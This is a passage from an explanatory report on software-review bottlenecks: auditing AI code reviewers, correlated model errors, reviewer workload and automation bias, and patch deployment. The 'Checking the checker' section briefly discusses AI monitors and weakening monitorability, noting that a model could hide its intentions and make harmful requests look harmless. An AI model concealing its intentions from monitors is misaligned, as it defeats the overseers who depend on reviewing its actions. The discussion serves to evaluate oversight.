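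### Checking the checker

If people can't check all the code, they can't check all of the AI reviewer's verdicts either. They could use another AI system to check the reviewer, but then somebody has to check that system. Supporters reply that people can end this chain of checks with an audit, because the size of an audit depends on how precise it has to be and not on how much the reviewer handles. With about 400 known errors, a team can measure a 10% miss rate to within three percentage points, whether the reviewer handles a thousand changes a day or a million.

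This is a strong argument, but if the miss rate stays the same, twelve times as many changes of the same quality will let through twelve times as many errors, even though the audit result is still 90%. The company would need a better reviewer just to keep the damage constant. It would also have to repeat the audit whenever the reviewer or the model writing the code changed.

Many teams check the problems that an AI reviewer flags rather than the changes it passes. In LeadDev's survey, 74% of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This catches false alarms, but finding what the tool missed requires checking a sample of the changes it passed.

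Using a second AI system as the auditor can mislead. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would give the same answer. They also underrate more accurate models, because they mark right answers as wrong on questions they get wrong themselves. Agreement between the two systems is weak evidence that their answers are correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of two graders that approve everything, and so agree 100% of the time without catching any errors.

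The Claude Code team turns each past incident into a test case for its reviewer, and it adopts a change to the reviewer only if the change raises the score. This gives the team a standard that doesn't depend on Claude's opinion, but the test cases mostly cover kinds of error that the team has already discovered.

Auditing also depends on the AI system behaving the same way when nobody is auditing it and leaving enough of a trail for a reviewer to follow. Both are becoming less safe to assume. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that developers typically have one leading model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. AISI has been testing whether such monitors can catch unwanted behaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported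 that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

This is a bigger problem for agents' actions than for bug reports or code. A reviewer can run a program without knowing what its author was thinking, but may need to see an agent's reasoning to tell whether a mistake was deliberate. OpenAI warns that Auto-review does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

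### Looking for independent evidence

The obvious way to address shared mistakes is to use a reviewer from a different company. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer writing as paddo (2026) examined five weeks of records in which other companies' models had reviewed changes after Claude. In 29 of 51 reviews, the second model found a serious bug. One bug counted a customer's refund twice, and another let a user read someone else's files.

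Paddo's separate trials suggest why a different model helps. On one change, a Claude model failed the same two tests in all four attempts, while a Gemini model passed them every time, so asking Claude again probably wouldn't have helped. But on another change, no company's model succeeded.

The records are rough, as paddo admits. A single large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 serious results, and some of the bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review. Claude also decided which of the second model's findings were real, and rejected about a quarter of them. There was no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs.

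Going by *SynthAVE*, using reviewers from different model families reduces shared mistakes but leaves most of them. If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad changes, both would miss 4.1% when they come from different families, compared with 5.8% when they come from the same one. The second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of good changes, and either can block a change, up to 20% of good changes get held up.

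Ordinary tests can add more than a second AI reviewer, even when they catch far fewer errors, if the two reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose one AI reviewer misses 10% of errors. Adding a second that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, lowers the share missed to 5.5%. Adding instead a test suite that catches only half of all errors, but whose misses are independent of the reviewer's, lowers it to 5%.

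A model that writes both the code and its tests may build the same misunderstanding into both, so the tests are not necessarily an independent check. Tests written before the change, or by someone working only from the requirements, are better evidence. Testing with random inputs is also better evidence, because it doesn't depend on any model's idea of what could go wrong. A machine-checked proof is stronger still, if somebody has confirmed that it proves the right thing.

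Human spot checks are the other main source of independent evidence, because people's blind spots probably differ somewhat from those of AI systems. AI review may or may not leave people more time for these checks, but they can use the time they have better if the AI system is good at flagging when it may be wrong.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patients' medical records, in which each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to guarantee 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and only 29.6% of the second's, about a quarter fewer. Even with the second system, people had to review almost a third of the cases to gain about 3.5 percentage points, so adding human checks can take a lot of work.

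### A test that could settle the matter

The most useful number would be the share of errors missed by one reviewer that the next one catches. To measure it, a team could collect changes with known errors and have several reviewers check them separately: the model that wrote the code, the same model a second time, a different company's model, a person and the test suite. For each error, the team would record who missed it. The same model's second review serves as a baseline, because any second look may find something. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) includes this comparison. A fair test would also count the correct code that reviewers break. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) accounts for this by checking whether the final program works better than the first draft.

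The test would need far more errors than most teams have recorded. If a reviewer misses 10% of errors, 1,000 known errors yield about 100 misses, enough to estimate what share of them a second check catches to within ten percentage points. A random sample of ordinary changes would contain far too few errors. In Jarmak's example, a random sample of 100 items contains two defects, so missing one changes the detection rate by 50 points.

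The known errors must also include some that reviewers tend to miss. A set containing only bugs that people or AI tools caught during review will overstate how well both perform. The team could add errors found only after release and errors planted deliberately.

A second experiment could test whether AI reviewers can safely replace people. For changes below a certain level of risk, a company would decide at random whether to require a human approver, then compare the incidents and rework that followed in each group. Unlike the Claude Code team's before-and-after figures, this would separate the effect of the review from improvements in the code. If 1% of changes normally cause an incident, the company would need about 7,700 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5%. Anthropic's main repository, at 30,000 changes a day, produces enough for both groups in just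 over half a day, though the incidents might take months to appear. Most organisations would first have to keep better records, since only 22% of respondents to LeadDev's survey said theirs tracked escaped defects.

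## Do human reviewers still catch errors as volume rises?

Requiring a human to approve every change depends on that person noticing when something is wrong. If reviewers notice less as work piles up, their approval protects users less than it seems to, and a company may do better to move them to the riskiest changes or to audits. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, even a sensible reviewer checks less when the queue is long. Several studies show how real reviewers respond to more work, but most measure how long reviews take or how much reviewers write, and very few measure how many errors reviewers find.

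### Before AI coding tools

In the 1970s Michael Fagan of IBM introduced the formal code inspection, in which a small group studied a program and then met to go through it together. Later researchers measured how fast people could read code and still find its defects. In 2009 Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk analysed records from a programming course and found that people who reviewed at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects in code. The result supports limiting review speed, but even reviewers who kept to that pace missed many defects.

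Many teams had poor code review habits long before AI, so a reviewer who complains today about a huge, unexplained change may be describing an old problem. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, cites a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers. Their main difficulties were getting timely feedback, reviewing large changes and understanding why someone had made a change. Only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of their code for the reviewer.

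Naito's example of patent examiners is still the best evidence that time itself matters. After a promotion cut their hours per application, the examiners searched less and granted more patents. The cut came with the promotion, so it wasn't a response to worse applications, and newly promoted examiners are presumably no less able than before. A promotion may also change an examiner's authority or mix of cases, so lack of time may not explain the whole effect.

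Patent examiners have a set number of hours for each application, but code reviewers can let the queue grow instead of hurrying, and many seem to have done so.

### Longer waits for review

At Meta, changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and the average change that a person submitted more than doubled in length. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, attribute over 80% of the growth to AI agents. Together these increases imply about three times as much code per developer (1.51 × 2.06 = 3.1) and, at a fixed reading speed, three times as many hours of review. The share of changes reviewed within a day fell, though the paper doesn't give the amount. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

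In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) estimate the effects of AI agents by comparing firms that adopted them at different times, because a before-and-after comparison of a single firm would also include the effects of other changes. Suppose reviews at one firm go from ten hours to sixteen after it adopts agents, while reviews at a firm that has not yet adopted them go from ten to eleven. The method attributes five of the six extra hours to the agents, assuming that review times would otherwise have changed by the same amount at both firms. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the time needed for legal checks, security approval and pilot projects varies between firms for reasons that have little to do with growth.

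The November version of their paper covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives its estimates of what happens after a firm adopts AI agents:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
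| Work spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Work spent on review | +43.4% |
| Tasks finished | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

The estimate for finished tasks is less certain than it looks in the table. The August version, which used data up to March, ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Agents may have become more useful after March, or the estimate may be sensitive to the sample.

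Other data show a similar gap between writing code and releasing it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found that AI tools cumulatively raised the number of saved code changes by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. This is consistent with a shortage of human attention somewhere between writing and release, but it does not show that the shortage is in review.

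*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells developer analytics. Faros compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use. In the periods of highest use, the median time in review was 441.5% longer, and 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review.

The second figure could reflect growth in total pull requests rather than teams giving up on review. If the total grew by about as much as it did at Chen and Stratton's firms, the unreviewed share would hardly have changed. The comparison also includes no firms that had not adopted AI, so it can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed in the meantime.

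### Are slower reviews more careful?

Woodruff, who writes about software design, had argued that most teams swamped with AI code end up approving it as a formality. He changed his mind after seeing the November figures. He now thinks the typical firm responds by "reading harder", and that reviews take longer because reviewers are catching problems and sending them back.

Review work rose by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, so reviewers did only about 6% more work on each pull request (1.434 ÷ 1.357 = 1.06). Since the amount of code rose by 44%, reviewers gave each line about as much attention as before. Most of the extra days were probably spent waiting for a reviewer to start or an author to reply.

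Code reviewers have kept their attention per line steady, which is still better than the patent examiners managed. They should be catching about the same share of errors as before, unless errors in AI-written code are harder to see than those in the code it replaced, in which case the same attention will catch a smaller share.

Reviewers can comment only on the problems they notice, so the rise in comments does not show whether they are missing more errors. Naito writes the number of errors that reviewers catch as *Vpd*, where *V* is the number of outputs, *p* is the share that contain an error and *d* is the chance that a reviewer detects it. The number they miss is *Vp*(1 − *d*). Suppose a team reviews 100 changes a month, 10% of them wrong, and catches 80% of the errors. It catches eight and misses two. If the team then gets 200 changes a month, 15% of them wrong, and catches only half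 the errors, it leaves nearly twice as many useful comments (fifteen instead of eight) but misses more than seven times as many errors (fifteen instead of two).

Bug reports are a better guide because they can reveal errors that reviewers missed. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer, even though firms were finishing somewhat more work. This is the strongest evidence that human reviewers are keeping up. But an error can take years to surface. Developers fixed the Copy Fail bug in 2026 by removing an optimisation from 2017. Woodruff adds that the paper has no data on outages, and that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

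Less disciplined projects may be doing worse. Bodkin and colleagues analysed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that human reviewers left fewer comments per line as the amount of code grew. The rate was much lower still for accounts that run many automated agents. By contrast, Chen and Stratton's estimates imply about 30% more comments per line at the firms they studied, although some of those comments may come from AI review tools, which 79% of the firms had adopted.

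Comments per line can mislead in either direction. If an agent adds a thousand lines of routine test code, the rate falls even if a reviewer reads every line and finds nothing to say. A reviewer who works with an agent in a private conversation may also correct many errors without leaving a comment on the pull request. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* warns that such reviews leave no trace in the records that most researchers use. The company Zed has built a tool in which developers write, review and merge code without opening a pull request.

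*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) comes closer to showing that reviewers lose vigilance. It analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Reviews also took about 3.5 times as long to arrive. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so easier work is not an obvious explanation.

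In the same projects over the same period, approval rates for human-written pull requests went down. If reviewers were merely overloaded, they would probably have approved more human work too. The pattern looks more like growing trust in the agents, which might be justified. With practice, people may learn which tasks an agent does well and which of its oddities are harmless. To tell good judgement from complacency, someone would have to check whether the agent pull requests approved later contained more errors.

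Meta's experience gives some support to taking human reviewers off routine code changes. Its RADAR system combines a risk score, an AI reviewer and ordinary checks, and accepts some low-risk changes without human review. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. According to a footnote, experts examined every incident and none was "deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", which seems to mean that a person would not have caught those errors either.

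RADAR's record is less impressive as a comparison with human reviewers because RADAR handles the changes least likely to go wrong. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the riskiest 10% of changes, by Meta's score, include 60% of those that cause incidents. These changes would cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest, whoever reviewed them. RADAR's results support using people to review the riskiest changes, but they don't show how well people review those changes when they are busy.

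### Volume, worse drafts and unread code

Review can get harder for three reasons. Reviewers may have too many changes to read. The changes may contain more errors, or errors that are harder to spot. Or authors may submit code they have not read, leaving the reviewer to work out what it does and why. Adding reviewers would help when there are too many changes, but a team whose authors don't read their code should first ask them to read it before submitting it.

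In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers about all three. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed a random sample of people who review code there, receiving 2,590 responses in July and August 2026.

Keeping up with reviews was difficult for 62% of those who answered the question, while 18% disagreed. Asked to compare their work with the time before authors used AI, 56% said keeping up was harder and 22% said it was easier. Around 300 people then compared how often they met particular problems:

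| Problem | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---:|---:|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The code looked right but was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |
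| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The author should have caught the problem first | 35% | 28% |

Of the possible reasons for weaker review, rising volume has the clearest support. Reviewers report larger changes, more pressure and less thorough reviews, and Meta's records show the same growth. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs". The patent evidence suggests that less time per item would make reviews worse even if the work being reviewed stayed the same.

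The answers on draft quality are mixed. Descriptions have improved, and tests are no worse overall, but more of the code is wrong in ways that are hard to notice. One interviewee described an "insidious" change in which AI fixed one problem but broke the way nearly everyone views their mail. The team noticed only after the change had gone in. A clear description and passing tests used to be signs that the author had been careful. If AI now supplies both even when the code is wrong, reviewers who still rely on them will trust some changes too much.

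Chen and Stratton's data also suggest that drafts got worse, since a larger share of changes needed revision after firms adopted agents. Longer pull requests cannot explain much of the rise in comments, because the estimates imply that the average pull request grew by only about 6%. But a reviewer may ask for changes because the author cannot explain the code, and a count of revisions does not distinguish those requests from ones prompted by coding errors.

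Most of the evidence on unread code comes from Newman and colleagues. Nearly half of respondents said authors were more often unable to explain their changes. One interviewee asked an author about a decision and was told, "AI just did this and I left it like that". Another spent a long review coaching an agent while the author only passed messages between them. Reviewers used to check code less closely when they trusted the colleague who wrote it. One now felt obliged to check every change as if an intern had written it, because a senior colleague's name no longer showed that the colleague had read the code.

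The survey supports this explanation less than the interviews do. The rise in problems that authors should have caught was not statistically significant, and respondents saw the same mistakes repeated across pull requests less often than before. The interviewees reviewed more code than most, and some worked with old code that AI handles badly, so they may see the worst cases. Only about 9% of the people invited took the survey, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

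All these answers depend on what reviewers notice and remember. A reviewer's impression of how common subtle errors are doesn't include the ones they missed.

Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much people used AI code review or saw its comments, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who did not. The most likely reason is that overloaded reviewers are quicker to try it, as one interviewee did after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. Most users also said that AI had made their reviews faster (68%) and better (78%). Reviewers can save time with AI and still struggle to keep up if their workload grows faster than the savings, but how they would have coped without AI cannot be determined from the survey.

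### Fatigue and automation bias

Reviewers can have enough time to review a change and still fail to concentrate on it. In the same survey, 56% agreed that code review drained them more than it did before AI, while 24% disagreed. About half said they had less patience and focus for it. The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. Houck cites earlier research in which developers said they would ideally spend about 7% of their time reviewing code, or under three hours of a 40-hour week.

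*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough, and a system that is rarely wrong encourages this. AI review can add to the problem. Among people who used AI review, 46% said that at least half the time they worried afterwards that they had not looked closely enough themselves. Newman and colleagues collected strategies for the other main problems with AI review but found none for this one.

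Explanations from the AI system may not help much. Naito cites research in which they often failed to reduce automation bias. Making people feel responsible has worked better. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who expected to account for their decisions checked more and showed less of the bias. This is part of the case for comprehension audits. It also suggests a simple remedy for unread code, requiring authors to review their own changes before asking anyone else to. Of the ways to use AI covered in the survey, respondents gave the highest rating to having authors run an AI review first, although nobody has yet shown that this reduces the number of errors that get past review.

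Heavy reliance on AI may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. If that holds in ordinary work, a company could keep the same number of reviewers and still lose review capacity. Many developers have also learned through code review, and 62% of respondents said their reviews now felt less like mentoring.

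### Measuring detection at several review loads

None of these studies can measure what share of errors reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many errors there were. An experiment can supply that number with *seeded errors*, known mistakes that the experimenters place among the changes under review. The company would then vary each reviewer's workload.

Suppose 72 reviewers each have two hours a day to review changes. Each reviewer spends two working weeks at each of three workloads, in random order, and one change in ten contains a deliberately planted error.

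| Changes per day | Minutes available for each | Seeded errors per reviewer | Seeded errors in total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 24 | 5 | 360 |
| 10 | 12 | 10 | 720 |
| 20 | 6 | 20 | 1,440 |

About 360 errors at each load would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 60%. Because every reviewer works at every load, differences in skill largely cancel out. The experimenters should also rotate the seeded errors so that the hardest ones don't all appear in the busy weeks. The share of changes with errors has to stay at one in ten at every load. If errors became rarer as the load rose, reviewers might miss more of them for that reason alone.

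The same experiment could separate the three explanations. Because the seeded errors are equally difficult at every load, a drop in the catch rate as load rises would be due to volume. To test the effect of draft quality, the experimenters could put the same error in a tidy change and in a cluttered one. To test the effect of unread code, they could randomly require some authors to read their change and explain it to a colleague before submitting it. If reviewers caught more errors in those authors' changes, or as many in less time, the requirement would be worth the extra work for authors.

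The test should run on a copy of the software, so that a seeded error that gets through does no harm. Reviewers would have to know that some changes contain seeded errors, which will probably make them more alert than usual, so the measured catch rates may be too high at every load. Errors copied from real incidents would be more realistic than invented ones. The experimenters should also count good changes that reviewers wrongly reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error.

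Reviewers must be free to leave work unfinished, as they are in their ordinary jobs. Some will review carefully and let the queue grow, while others will skim to clear it, so the company needs to record both the number of changes left over and the errors missed in approved changes. If reviewers still catch the same share of errors at 20 changes a day and only the queue grows, requiring human approval delays changes but still protects users. If they catch 70% of errors at five changes a day and 40% at 20, the company has a reason to cap each person's load and move people away from changes that tests or AI reviewers can handle.

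## Is the shortage in checking findings or in acting on them?

Even if reviewers caught every error at any workload, nobody would be safer until someone fixed the confirmed flaws and installed the fixes. When fixing is slower than checking, faster checking only leaves more confirmed flaws waiting to be fixed. An organisation therefore needs to know which step is slowest before it pays for more review.

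The shortage differs between organisations. Companies that run other people's software mostly struggle to install fixes, while a project like curl mostly lacks people who can judge reports.

### Writing, testing and installing

Acting on a flaw involves at least three jobs: writing a patch, testing that it works and breaks nothing else, and installing it everywhere the software runs. In Luta Security's *AI Vulnerability Coordination at Vulnapalooza* (2026), Katie Moussouris, a co-author of the international standards for handling vulnerabilities, describes patch creation and patch deployment as separate bottlenecks. She adds that when AI supplies a patch, people still have to confirm that it doesn't break anything.

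Anthropic's count of 629 known patches for 5,087 reports is about creating patches, while Microsoft's patch release of 14 July 2026 shows how many there can be to deploy. *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports at least 570 fixes, almost three times June's total, which was itself a record. *Microsoft just released its biggest Patch Tuesday ever* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives the number as 622. Microsoft attributed the growth to AI-assisted discovery.

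Microsoft had already confirmed these flaws and written the patches, so its customers mainly had to test and install them, along with patches from other vendors. Google's June releases contained more than 900 security fixes, Adobe moved to two releases a month, and Cisco, Mozilla and Oracle also began shipping updates more often.

Installing a patch is harder across a bank than on one laptop, because the bank has to find every machine that needs it, check that its own programs still run, and choose a time when a restart will do little harm. *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the bank brought in 1,000 outside contractors to work alongside 3,000 existing staff on patches and other fixes for flaws that Mythos and other AI models had found. The bank's chief executive said it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars in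 a quarter, but that sum also covered work on money-laundering rules, so the cost of the fixes is unknown. Some of the contractors may have been assessing flaws rather than fixing them.

Verizon, the US telecoms company, provides broader evidence in its yearly report on data breaches. It studied how quickly more than 13,000 organisations patched flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43, CyberScoop reported. Over the same period, the median number of these flaws that an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16, according to CISO Platform.

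Multiplying these figures gives about 4.2 fixed flaws per organisation in both years (38% of 11 and 26% of 16). This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but a steady number of fixes is what we would expect if teams were already working at capacity. Security Point Break (2026) reports that Verizon's count of fixes of all kinds did rise, by about 30% to 63.7 million, but the number of open flaws across all machines rose by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million.

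This is strong evidence of a shortage of action, because flaws in CISA's catalogue need little checking. Attackers have already exploited them, which shows that they are real and that they matter. The shortage also predates the flood of 2026. CPO Magazine points out that Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the latest AI models could have had any effect.

OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports a survey of 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. Asked why fixes get postponed, 28% named the risk of breaking something and 22% named lack of time. Abby Kearns, who wrote the article, runs a company that helped sponsor the survey. If the answers are representative, hiring more people would address only some of the delay. A team that is afraid of breaking things needs better tests and a quick way to undo a bad update.

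### Did hurried patches cause the November outages?

That fear seemed to come true in November 2026, when outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within about a week. Hendrix and Faler, citing press reports, linked the outages to the rush to patch.

The public evidence for that link is thin. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the explanations available by 24 November. Officials said the FAA's problem began when workers at a site in Arkansas replaced copper wire with fibre-optic cable, which flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system. That was maintenance, but not a security patch. JPMorgan Chase blamed a "software bug", which may or may not have come from a patch. Apple blamed "an internal update" and did not say what was in it.

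Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the outages were separate events associated with "maintenance and technical changes", and ruled out a coordinated attack. Some analysts found it plausible that security work had played a part. Vasant Dhar, a data science professor at New York University, said nobody had "fully explained anything".

Hurried patches may therefore have caused some of the outages, but nobody has publicly shown that they caused any. The FAA case supports the more general point that changes to old systems can have unexpected effects. An organisation could learn more from its own records by comparing how often outages follow security patches with how often they follow other changes.

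### Why curl has the opposite problem

At curl, by contrast, the shortage seems to be in checking. Stenberg says that judging a report there usually takes longer than fixing a confirmed flaw. More people to write patches would therefore not help curl much.

curl's circumstances explain a good deal of this. Its maintainers know the code well, and they have a large set of automatic tests that can quickly show whether a fix has broken something. In the October slides, Stenberg also notes that curl keeps its interfaces stable so that users can always move to the newest version. The team puts the fix in the next release and leaves the installation to others.

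A bank has almost the reverse job. When a patch arrives from Microsoft, the bank has little reason to doubt that the flaw is real, but it may have to change thousands of machines, some of which run old programs that the patch could break.

Stenberg's account and the Verizon figures are compatible, because the same flaw can wait first to be checked and then for its fix to be installed. Suppose a report waits three weeks at curl before anyone reads it, and the team then needs two days to judge it and an hour to fix it. A bank that uses curl takes another six weeks to install the new version. Writing the patch faster would save at most an hour. More people to judge reports could save most of the first three weeks, and faster installation could save most of the last six.

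curl's experience also casts some doubt on what Anthropic's figures show. The dashboard makes patching look like the slowest stage, but a report without a patch may still be waiting for a maintainer to decide whether it matters. An acknowledgement shows only that a maintainer has responded. If many projects resemble curl, part of the gap between acknowledged and patched reports comes from a shortage of judgement. Anthropic could separate the two by recording when maintainers accept each flaw as worth fixing.

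### Can AI write the patches?

If AI could write reliable patches, it would help projects that are slow to fix flaws. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested whether two models, OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, could do this. The security company called the bad patches FLAWED, short for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects".

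The researchers chose six recent flaws in open-source software, including Copy Fail. For each flaw, they combined three working environments with nine different prompts, and had each model make 20 attempts at every combination. That came to 540 patches per model for each flaw, or 6,480 in all. Some prompts contained correct information about the cause and the right kind of fix, while others contained mistakes. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix. The rest turned out as follows:

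| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---:|
| Closed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Closed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected more than 67% of the patches to be clean. Some patches changed other behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input along with malicious input, which could cause the kind of breakage that makes companies slow to install updates.

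More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were also fragile, because they blocked a route to the dangerous code and left the code itself in place. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, an attacker could send text that an unsafe component would run as a command. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the text, whereas a proper fix would have replaced the component with a restricted one. A reproducer may not reveal the difference, because the known attack fails either way, but an attacker may find another input that gets through the weaker patch.

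When the prompts contained only carefully checked information, 31% of the patches were clean, compared with 15% when the information about the cause or the fix was wrong. A mistake in checking a report can therefore halve the chance of a clean patch, but even with perfect checking, most of these patches are unusable as they stand.

These results probably understate how well AI would handle an ordinary flaw. Keith Hoodlet, one of the researchers, says in an interview, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), that the team wanted severe flaws whose fixes touched more than one file. The flaws also had to be less than two months old, so that the models would not have seen the fixes in training. Most flaws reported to curl are much less serious. 1Password also limited what the models could spend and used default settings, and it says critics thought these limits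 might have held the models back.

The large number of patches can also make the average success rate look more precise than it is. The researchers tested thousands of patches, but for only six flaws, and the success rate varied widely from flaw to flaw. A different six could have produced a quite different average. The models date from mid-2026, and newer ones may do better.

An attempt cost $2.11 on average with OpenAI's model and $2.81 with Anthropic's, including automatic validation. At a 26% success rate, a clean patch would cost about $8 to $11. Those figures exclude the work a person must do to identify the clean patches. If reviewing each patch takes an hour, a maintainer spends almost four hours for each clean one. That saves time only if the fix would take longer to write by hand.

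If automatic tests threw out two-thirds of the bad patches and kept all the good ones, about half of the remaining patches would be clean, and the maintainer would need only two hours for each. Anthropic similarly advised 1Password to check patches by running them rather than reading them, and to keep experts as the final reviewers. It also said that patch generation has outpaced verification. Automating patch writing can therefore shift the shortage from acting on findings back to checking.

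### What delay costs

In 2025, attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of the breaches Verizon studied, more often than by any other route. Moussouris, who cites the figure, writes that attackers overwhelmingly used flaws that already had a patch. In those cases, somebody had found the flaw, confirmed it and written a fix, but the victim had not installed it.

Attackers exploit flaws much faster than most organisations patch them. CISO Platform reports that most exploitation begins within a week of disclosure, and that by Verizon's count even organisations with strong patching programmes have 60 to 70% of known exploited flaws open after seven days.

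New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI reduces the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation, and advises organisations to assume that attackers will get in. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, possibly before the flaw is announced, which makes it harder to keep flaws secret while maintainers prepare a fix.

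Ratings of how easy a flaw is to exploit, such as those Microsoft gives its own flaws, may also be out of date. Krebs quotes Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable, who says Anthropic's Mythos Preview produced working demonstrations of attacks for 13 of 14 flaws that Microsoft had rated less likely or unlikely to be exploited. This shows that AI can attack such flaws, but not that criminals will. So far, attackers have used only a small share of newly published flaws, so most delays probably do no harm and a few do a great deal.

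The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses involved were new, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency said that AI does not make established security practices obsolete, but gives organisations that neglect the basics less room for error. Those basics include prompt patching, so organisations already behind on it have little reason to feel reassured.

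A week later the agency's tone was more urgent. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, and NCSC told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that this "changes the risk calculus". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. Few organisations could patch everything that fast, since the median time to patch known exploited flaws is 43 days. Taking a system off the public internet is often more realistic, because a single change protects it against many flaws, including undiscovered ones.

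Patching within hours also conflicts with other sensible advice. After Microsoft's July release, Krebs suggested that ordinary users might wait a few days in case the patches caused trouble. Waiting is worthwhile if

fall in the chance of a bad patch × cost of an outage > days waited × daily chance of an attack × cost of an attack.

Suppose that waiting three days gives other people time to discover faulty patches, which cuts the chance of installing one from 2% to 0.5%. If an outage would cost $100,000, waiting saves $1,500 on average. But if a successful attack would cost $5 million and has a 0.01% chance of happening each day, three days of waiting also costs $1,500 on average, which cancels the saving. The daily chance is probably higher than 0.01% for a server exposed to the internet if attackers are already using the flaw, so its owner should patch at once. It may well be lower for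 a machine behind several other defences, in which case the owner should take a few days to test the patch first.

### How an organisation can find its scarce step

An organisation can start by recording when each finding arrives, when somebody confirms it, and when the fix is written, tested and installed. If the queue for a step keeps growing, that step can't keep up. But a slow early step may hide a slower one later in the process. If checkers pass on only five flaws a week, the people who test fixes will seem to have plenty of time.

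To avoid this, the organisation can work out how busy each step would be if every earlier step kept up. Suppose a company receives 50 reports a week, of which 20 need a fix:

| Step | Items per week | Hours each | Hours needed | Hours available | Utilisation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Checking reports | 50 | 1 | 50 | 60 | 0.83 |
| Writing fixes | 20 | 2 | 40 | 80 | 0.50 |
| Testing fixes | 20 | 5 | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
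| Installing fixes | 20 | 3 | 60 | 75 | 0.80 |

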